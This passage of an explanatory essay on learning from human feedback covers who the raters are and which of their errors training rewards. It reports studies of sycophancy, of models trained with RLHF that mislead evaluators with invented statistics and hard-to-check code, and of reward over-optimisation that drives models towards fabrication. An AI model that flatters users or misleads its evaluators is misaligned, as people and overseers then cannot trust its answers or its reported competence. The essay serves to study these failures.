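| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range did not help by itself, and using its average was worse than using an ordinary reward model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, which cut errors on jailbreaks by almost half compared with the ordinary model but lowered helpfulness by 2 percentage points. These results are for reward models, and no chatbot was trained with them. The hidden difference was also unusually clear, since it was between two tasks with nearly opposite instructions. Differences between people are probably harder to detect.

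Cautious scoring also lets whoever dislikes an answer most almost veto it. That is sensible for instructions on overriding a reactor's controls, but if jokes and political opinions were scored the same way, the chatbot would be left with only the answers that nobody minds. In the college example, the company could learn from a wide spread that students disagree about the Pell Grant, but not which of them need the money.

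## Whose judgements end up in the model

Learning a range of scores doesn't capture the views of people who were never asked for scores. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews research up to February 2023, including 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. In most of those 50, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model.

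### Who has been asked

In Anthropic's 2022 project, 20 people gave 80 percent of the feedback. In WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a search engine, five people gave half. In at least 13 of the papers, researchers also did some of the work themselves, such as writing starter questions or judging the results. Kirk and colleagues describe the raters as overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34. But only nine papers documented their raters well, so nobody can check how well that description fits the raters in the other papers.

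OpenAI sent InstructGPT's raters a voluntary survey, and 19 replied. Ouyang and colleagues reported that 22 percent of the respondents were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and that about three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI's screening of applicants would have removed some of the differences that nationality might have made, so it doesn't follow that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi views.

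OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers have been quite secretive about their methods since 2022, according to Zajko's *Autocompleting inequality* (2025). In its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude 4, Anthropic mentions workers from data platforms who choose between answers and test for safety. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI lists "human trainers" among its sources of data. Neither company gives the number of raters, their countries or their ages. Nvidia's reports from 2025 and 2026 at least name the datasets its human comparisons came from.

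### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Researchers who can't find out who the raters were can still check whose opinions the model resembles. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. No model matched people over 65 well. OpenAI had trained its human-feedback models on demonstrations as well as ratings, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the shift.

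Researchers usually measure how closely a model's answers match a group's with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of percentages into another. Suppose a question has four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent between them. A model that always answers "a great deal" is a distance of 1 from the group, because 30 percent of people would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three. Dividing that by the largest possible distance, 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a match score of 0.67. A model that gives each answer 25 percent of the time gets a higher score, 0.83, even though it favours no answer.

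Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied this kind of measure to seven public reward models, converting each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages. On PRISM, the best match with respondents as a whole was 0.930 and the worst was 0.732. These figures use a different distance because the PRISM answers have no natural order. The match varied more between reward models than between groups of respondents. Part of that may be an artefact, since a reward model that scores every answer nearly the same will resemble the even spread above and match most groups fairly well.

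The ranking of groups was steadier, as all seven reward models tended to favour the same ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest across income groups (0.91) and weak across ethnic groups (0.30). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. That is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models, though the two audits covered different things. The seven reward models date from around 2023 and learned from public datasets, so they show little about the raters behind current chatbots. Elle also found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer a reward model away from its biases.

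*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) raises a more basic objection to audits of this sort. It argues that forcing a model to pick from a list reveals little about what it writes when it can answer freely. Models often refuse such questions, and rewording the prompt can change the choice. Elle avoids refusals by scoring the options directly, but her method is even less like a conversation. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose between "a great deal" and "some"; a more typical user asks whether their town should take in more refugees and gets a four-paragraph answer.

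### Changing the raters and retraining

An experiment can show more than an audit because the researchers control who does the rating. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety training, so many were likely objectionable. Raters disagreed about 85 percent of the replies.

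Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages probably describe odds rather than points on the scale, because they come from a regression on ordered categories. The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, each on the same amount of data from a single group. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

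| What the researchers changed | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Every rating kept instead of unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | −0.203 |

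The raters' identity made a difference of 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on the whole set of toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the effect of replacing male raters with female ones. The effects were also limited to the quality that people had rated; for example, women's toxicity ratings didn't make a model more emotionally aware.

How staff combined the ratings mattered more. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, because keeping every rating worked best. The amount of data may explain part of this result. Only about 15 percent of replies got unanimous ratings, so a model trained on those alone had far fewer examples. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating (−0.229 against −0.242), even though it leaves only one score per reply. Majority voting seems to lose information that averaging keeps, probably about how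 strongly people felt.

I would be an odd sort of neutrality, though, that depended on GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini, which judged the models, agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but it too learned what counts as emotional awareness from people. Conservative and Black raters rated the original replies higher for emotional awareness, which suggests they were looking for something slightly different. A model trained on their ratings might seem less emotionally aware to GPT-4o-mini and more so to them. A fairer test would have let each group judge all the models.

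Raters in the same group also disagreed with one another. Within each of the six groups, agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was between 0.33 and 0.44. Two liberal women could easily disagree about a reply, so a rater's group is a weak guide to what that rater thinks.

### Values that come from earlier training

If changing the raters changes so little, a model's values may come mainly from somewhere else. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models through post-training to see when their opinions changed. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion and let the models write freely, which avoids the main objection to multiple-choice audits. GPT-4o then classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92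 percent.

Most of the change in the models' replies came from imitating example answers. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, supportive replies rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the training data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

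Bhatia and colleagues report that training on two popular sets of comparisons afterwards changed much less than imitation did, but their own results are more mixed. On climate change, imitation raised support by 38 points, while the later training raised it by 27 points with one method and 20 with PPO.

Their explanation for the smaller changes is convincing, however. In these datasets, the winning and losing answers usually take the same position and differ in style or length. If a rater compares two neutral replies about immigration and picks the clearer one, the model learns about clarity. To test this, the researchers generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides for 9,453 prompts. DPO then raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers won, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the opposing answers won. PPO barely moved it in either direction,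 probably because of the penalty for leaving the starting point. A smaller β, which weakens that penalty, allowed more change.

In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about Gemini, a commercial model. The team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and imitation together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. It had expected otherwise, and warned against assuming that the finding applies to other companies' models.

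Reward models carry values from pretraining too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten public reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-token answer. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had studied two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. Among the ten models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The researchers found the same difference in the Gemma and Llama language models, including the versions that had only been pretrained.

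They then trained their own reward models to see whether more human comparisons would remove the gap. It narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Making it small took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 contains. Even then, a gap remained between models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the other two. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a reward model's preference for "Freedom" may have no visible effect on its scores for advice about a lease. But the raters were the same in each comparison, so they can't have caused the difference.

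A model trained on another model's answers still depends on human judgement. WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with its own raters and rules. A model that imitates these answers takes on some of those people's judgements, though its developer never hired them and may not know who they were. The same thing probably happens when Nvidia trains on answers from DeepSeek's models. In such cases, a survey of the developer's own raters would miss the people whose judgements influenced the model most.

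### Fine-tuning as social ordering

Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the raters' employers matter more than the raters. He describes fine-tuning as "social ordering", meaning that it determines which distinctions between groups of people a chatbot will repeat and which it will suppress. In pretraining, the model learns the hierarchies in its text, such as male doctors and female nurses. The company then tells raters what to mark down, and the model learns to avoid it. Users find ways around the restrictions, the company closes them, and the cycle repeats.

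Zajko's evidence comes mostly from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When asked who was getting married, an early version of GPT-4 made up a couple called Lisa and Mark. The version released at launch replied with a request for more context. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT raters covered ten protected classes, including race, sex, age and disability. Zajko points out that economic class rarely appears in such lists. He argues that companies remove only the inequalities that could embarrass them, and that the real aim of "safety" is to make a product they can sell.

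The theory that commercial interest shapes these decisions explains a good deal, but perhaps too easily. OpenAI protected its reputation by announcing that its image generator would show more varied people. In August 2024, Zajko asked the generator for 40 portraits of a veterinarian, and the results were racially uniform. He suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to avoid a scandal like the one Google faced when Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Commercial interest can explain both decisions, but it could also have explained the opposite ones. Zajko acknowledges that he can't confirm what OpenAI changed, and he calls his experiments a "poke" rather than an audit.

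Some findings would count against his theory. A dated record of changes might show that companies correct biases as often before bad publicity as after it. Internal documents might show that a company kept a rule that drove customers away and had no legal or public relations benefit. *Value Drifts* already suggests one limit to the theory. The people who compiled WildChat and Alpaca mainly wanted models to follow instructions, yet the choice between the two datasets changed a model's position on immigration. If that is common, some of the ordering happens by accident, and commercial interests don't explain its direction.

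### Attempts to ask more people

PRISM, the dataset in which some people gave the same greeting very different scores, was meant to gather ratings from a much wider range of people. Its participants came from 75 countries. About 1,400 of them held 8,000 conversations with 21 models, chose their own subjects and scored the replies. They did not decide how any particular chatbot should behave. Researchers have used the results to test models, as Elle and Bhatia and colleagues did, and anyone who trains a model on the results can choose which participants' ratings to include.

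The Community Alignment dataset, from a team that included researchers at Meta, addresses a different weakness. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the answers of 21 leading models varied much less than people's preferences did. If the available answers are all alike, a more diverse panel can't show how its preferences differ, the same problem Bhatia and colleagues found in older datasets. The team therefore generated more varied answers and had participants choose among four at each turn. These choices are public, but developers don't have to use them.

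Wider recruitment doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn what the new people have in common. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different selections of raters. They measured memorisation of each comparison by how much better the model predicted the rater's choice when it had seen that comparison in training. For example, if it gave that choice a 90 percent chance after seeing the comparison and 60 percent otherwise, memorisation would be 30 points.

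In the English part of Community Alignment, predictions for unseen raters were much worse when those raters had no more than a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, added to include more people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their English and the subjects they discussed did not differ from those of other raters. The model had apparently memorised these raters' choices without learning much that applied to others like them. It's unclear whether this had to do with education or with how the second group joined. Either way, a developer could include such people in its data and still have a reward model that served them badly.

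Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives minorities a fixed share of the decision. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as half women. The software fills the seats with simulated raters and combines their predicted verdicts. When 18 content moderators chose juries this way, the verdict changed for 14 percent of comments. The real raters have no say in how the developer allots the seats.

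The method depends on having each person's past ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that telling a model a rater's gender, age, race and education did little to improve its predictions, while training it on the rater's own judgements improved them by a relatively large margin. A shortcut is to tell an AI judge to answer as, say, a Black woman. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 11 such profiles. When the judges rated politeness, only five profiles moved the score in the direction that the group actually differed from the average, about as many as expected by chance. The profiles mostly pushed scores in the same direction, regardless of the group they described.

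In 2023, Anthropic let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on each other's suggestions. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. It trained one model on the public's list and another on its own list. The two did about equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group.

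The public's list shared about half its content with Anthropic's. Staff moderated the suggestions, merged similar ones and rewrote them in a form suitable for training. They also left out statements on which the main groups of voters disagreed, including whether the common good should come before individual liberty. This produced a list most people could accept, but it left the hardest questions unresolved. Anthropic later used a principle from the project, about respect for disabled people, in Claude 3, but the company chose which principle to adopt.

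In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a consultation on its Model Spec, a document that guides training. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those the Spec implied, found that they mostly agreed, and revised the Spec where it thought the participants were right. It rejected some other proposals, including one to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass persuasion. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of models trained with the old and new versions, so the consultation's effect on chatbots' answers is hard to judge.

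### Who should decide

Both sides can cite OpenAI's refusal on political content. A company can be sued for what its product does. It may also know more than a survey panel about how people misuse the product, and it can fix a bad rule within days. A thousand volunteers carry no such responsibility, and a majority of them might approve of something that harms a minority. Coyne, too, would let a company decide how its own product talks. Users who dislike the result can switch to another product.

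Switching chatbots may not give users much choice, though, if leading models vary less than people do and developers train on each other's models' answers. A chatbot's position on immigration also affects people who have never used it. Kirk and colleagues consider it dangerous for small independent groups to make value judgements with such wide effects, and they recommend staying close to existing law, which has at least some democratic basis. Ali and colleagues want expert knowledge to support public participation, not replace it. Neither proposal settles which public should decide. A thousand Americans can't represent users in India, and a worldwide majority might reject protections that one country's voters have chosen.

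Coyne would give raters real authority over whether a chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy, but so far the developer has kept the final say even on that question. A company could change that by promising in advance to accept a panel's decision on a particular question, or to publish its reasons for overruling it.

To have real authority, such a panel would need to oversee the written rules, the demonstrations and the choice of which answers people see, as well as compare answers. If the candidate answers all take the same side, its members can vote only on the wording, and if the model has already learned its position by imitating demonstrations, their votes may hardly change it.

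## Errors that human ratings reward

Even a perfectly representative panel with real authority would approve some wrong answers, because its members wouldn't recognize the errors. Raters reward whatever looks right to them in the time they have. They can almost always tell whether a poem rhymes, but when asked about an operetta they have never seen, they may prefer a confident, made-up answer to an honest summary with gaps.

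Developers want correct answers, but checking an answer can take several experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, developers settle for a reward model's prediction of whether people judging quickly will approve of an answer. Training can therefore raise predicted approval without raising actual approval, or raise both without making the answers more correct.

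### Agreeing with the user

The best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. All five gave kinder comments on an argument or poem if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

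To find out whether human ratings encourage chatbots to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

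The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. These results are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

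Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation probably contributed to it.

### How a small bias grows

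Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model makes sycophancy more common. Let p be the probability, before training, that a model endorses a false belief in the user's prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over the model's endorsing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. If training reaches its best possible solution, then

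change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Sycophancy therefore increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if it is smaller.

If raters choose the answer that endorses a false belief 55 percent of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by 7.4. A model that endorsed the belief 20 percent of the time before training will do so 65 percent of the time afterwards. A model that started at 1 percent will reach only 7 percent, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost always gives the same kind of answer. So a model that rarely endorsed the false belief before training has some protection against its raters' bias.

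When training is gentle (a large β), whether it increases or reduces endorsement depends only on whether endorsing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference back to the raters. For every pair of one endorsing and one correcting answer, there are some odds that raters choose the endorsing one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the reward model will favour endorsement exactly when the logarithm of these odds, averaged over all pairs, is positive.

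Gentle training can reduce sycophancy even when raters favour the endorsing answer in most pairs. Suppose they choose it 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but find it so bad in the tenth that they choose it only 5 percent of the time. The log-odds of choosing it are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is negative and gentle training will reduce sycophancy.

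To see how often real reward models favour answers that endorse a mistake, the researchers added mistaken beliefs to factual questions and collected 128 answers to each, half written to endorse the mistake and half to correct it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others.

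That result follows partly from the method, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. But they had measured the bias on a different model's answers, so it carried over from one model to another. Training with PPO is closer to what developers do, and a model trained that way was also more sycophantic than its predecessor, though this doesn't show how much of the increase came from the raters.

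Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if endorsing answers don't have the advantage. In the 55 percent example it is 0.20, which cancels the gap, so the model still endorses the false belief 20 percent of the time. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires software to identify false beliefs and the answers that endorse them, and a model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. The researchers did not test their version, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

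They also conjecture that ratings will be more biased when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's raters did in 2022. A rater who believes a myth and asks about it may reward the model for agreeing.

### How much do raters favour agreement?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic. A 2026 Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues), therefore used an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The study applied the grader to three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

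| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed with the user equally. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people generally like it. Judging by the last column of the table, that explanation may still hold for some groups of raters, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena.

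But even a weak preference in the ratings can strongly affect the model. HH-RLHF's raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time, excluding ties. If a reward model learned only that tendency, and β was 0.1, a model that endorsed false beliefs 20 percent of the time would end up doing so 90 percent of the time. With Community Alignment, the figure would be 40 percent. A good reward model would do better by learning to tell valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so they can't say how well reward models learn that distinction.

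### Persuasive wrong answers

A model can also mislead raters when the user has expressed no opinion. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They trained small models with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

For the reading task, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They could see the passage and the model's argument, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests.

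| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

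Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5 percent was worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One answer on academic publishing supported its wrong conclusion with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

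In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused this. They went through the code and found that the reading model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model had not seen the passage at all, so training could reward an argument for being persuasive but had almost no way to reward it for being correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

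They repeated the training that used the general reward model, but with a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern, in which the score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. They tested only this one of the three cases and used no human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was a deliberate part of a realistic design.

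The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, but that is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, since few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer. Both studies support the narrower claim that training rewards persuasion when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to be right. A rater who has five minutes for a three-hour video similarly lacks information.

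### Confidence and length

Style can hide errors even when nobody is arguing for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or wordy. They also cite an experiment in which developers used a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes to train a language model, whose answers became longer and worse.

Longer answers are harder to check. Suppose a rater has time to check five claims. That covers every claim in a five-claim answer, but if an answer has 20 claims and one is wrong, the rater has only a 25 percent chance of finding it. Assertiveness can also mislead raters. A rater who doesn't know when a bridge opened can't tell whether "1879" or "probably around 1880, but I'm not sure" is more accurate, but "1879" sounds more like the answer of someone who knows.

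*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward favouring length and confidence over accuracy will push models towards detailed fabrications. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. Length can hide mistakes, and Wen and colleagues showed that hard-to-read programs can too.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model also makes mistakes that no rater would make, and stronger training exploits them more. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem, called over-optimisation, in 2022. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, Gao and his colleagues found that training a model too hard against an imperfect learned reward can make its true performance worse. As training gets stronger, the learned score keeps rising, while true quality rises at first and then falls.

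The formula for the best solution to RLHF produces the same curve. Suppose that before training a model gives a vague, useless answer 60 percent of the time, a correct one 39 percent of the time and a polished fabrication 1 percent of the time. The reward model gives these answers scores of 0, 2 and 3, so it is right about the useless answer but wrong about the fabrication. Lowering β makes the training stronger:

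| β | Average learned score | Correct answers | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.81 | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 82% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2.58 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At first, correct answers mostly replace useless ones, so quality and score rise together. Once the useless answers are gone, the chatbot can raise its score only by fabricating more often. A developer who watched only the score would see steady progress throughout.

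This is why Shapira and colleagues limit their rule about average rewards to gentle training. In the example, the incorrect answers average only 0.05 before training, compared with 2 for the correct ones, and gentle training makes the model more accurate. Under strong training, the rare fabrications that score 3 matter far more than the average.

Chandna and colleagues saw part of this curve when they reran Wen and colleagues' original set-up. The learned score rose while accuracy fell slightly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite later work showing that direct methods such as DPO, which leave out the reward model, can over-optimise too.

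### Invented facts

Nelson blamed ChatGPT's wrong plot summaries on a lack of feedback about those plots. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) instead traces fabrication to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't use general patterns to work out rare facts, such as the birthday of an obscure person whom the text mentions once. It tends to produce a plausible date instead.

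Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of 100 answers correctly. If it guesses every time, it will score about 10 points and make about 90 false statements. If it says "I don't know" every time, it will score zero. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will therefore pick the one that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists many well-known tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

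If a wrong answer instead lost the model three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it had more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

Nelson's examples fit both explanations. People have written far more about *The Lord of the Rings* than about *The Pirates of Penzance*, and users have probably asked ChatGPT about it more often. Either the extra text or the extra feedback could explain why ChatGPT summarized it better.

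The two explanations imply different remedies. If a company paid for 1,000 ratings of answers about operettas, Nelson would expect better answers about operettas. If Kalai and colleagues are right, a model would still guess about unfamiliar operettas unless the raters gave credit for admitting ignorance, and a model that learned to admit ignorance should do so on other subjects too.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of changing the scoring. Models were trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers could be checked automatically, including a set of mathematics problems, and also earned some reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. So changing the scoring can reduce false statements without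 giving the model any new information about the subject. The experiment doesn't show that a model that learns to say "I don't know" in mathematics will also do so on questions about operettas.

Nelson was right that people's judgements can reduce fabrication, but the kind of judgement matters at least as much as the topic. A rater who doesn't know a story's plot and prefers a detailed summary to "I'm not sure" will make fabrication worse, and more ratings of that kind won't help.

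### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Pretraining encourages calibration, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs.

Training on ratings can make a model overconfident, because it can turn a 60/40 split among raters into near certainty. If the raters' favourite answer to a difficult factual question had a 60 percent chance of being right, the model would be much too sure of it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training.

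Users don't usually see these probabilities, only what the chatbot writes about its confidence. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, those statements were a poor guide, because assistants that had said they were highly confident in a correct answer still gave it up when the user questioned it.

### When the judge can check

Human feedback also removes errors. InstructGPT made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks based on a supplied text, where a rater can compare the answer with the source. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on harmlessness comparisons rarely scored a harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt above a harmless one. A rater can often recognise instructions for a crime without special knowledge.

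Better judges can make a large difference on harder questions. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers to the reading questions. Evaluators with three minutes disagreed with those answers more than 40 percent of the time, even before training. The model's arguments may have caused some of that disagreement, so it doesn't measure the value of extra time alone.

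Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge would reduce sycophancy. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and had a judge choose the best one. When the judge was Claude 2's reward model, about 75 percent of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With a judge that always chose a truthful answer over a sycophantic one, about 25 percent still were, because the model sometimes hadn't written a truthful answer.

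### Error rates in recent models

Claude 1.3's 98 percent dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current chatbots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, to Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. Each model answered 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement with a claim that it should have challenged or qualified. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent, or about six messages, to 47.88 percent. Some Claude models were near the low end.

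These rates come from messages designed to provoke errors, so ordinary users should see fewer such errors. Small differences between models mean little, because the AI grader disagreed with human judges on about 8 percent of the examples used to check it. But a range from almost zero to almost half is far too wide for grading errors to explain. Heavy sycophancy is therefore avoidable with current training methods, although the study doesn't show what the developers of the best models did differently.

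Mathematics remained difficult for the models of 2025. On BrokenMath, a test made from subtly false versions of competition problems, even the best model tested went along with the false claim 29 percent of the time. Neither BrokenMath nor the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues measures how often a model gets facts wrong when the user hasn't suggested anything.

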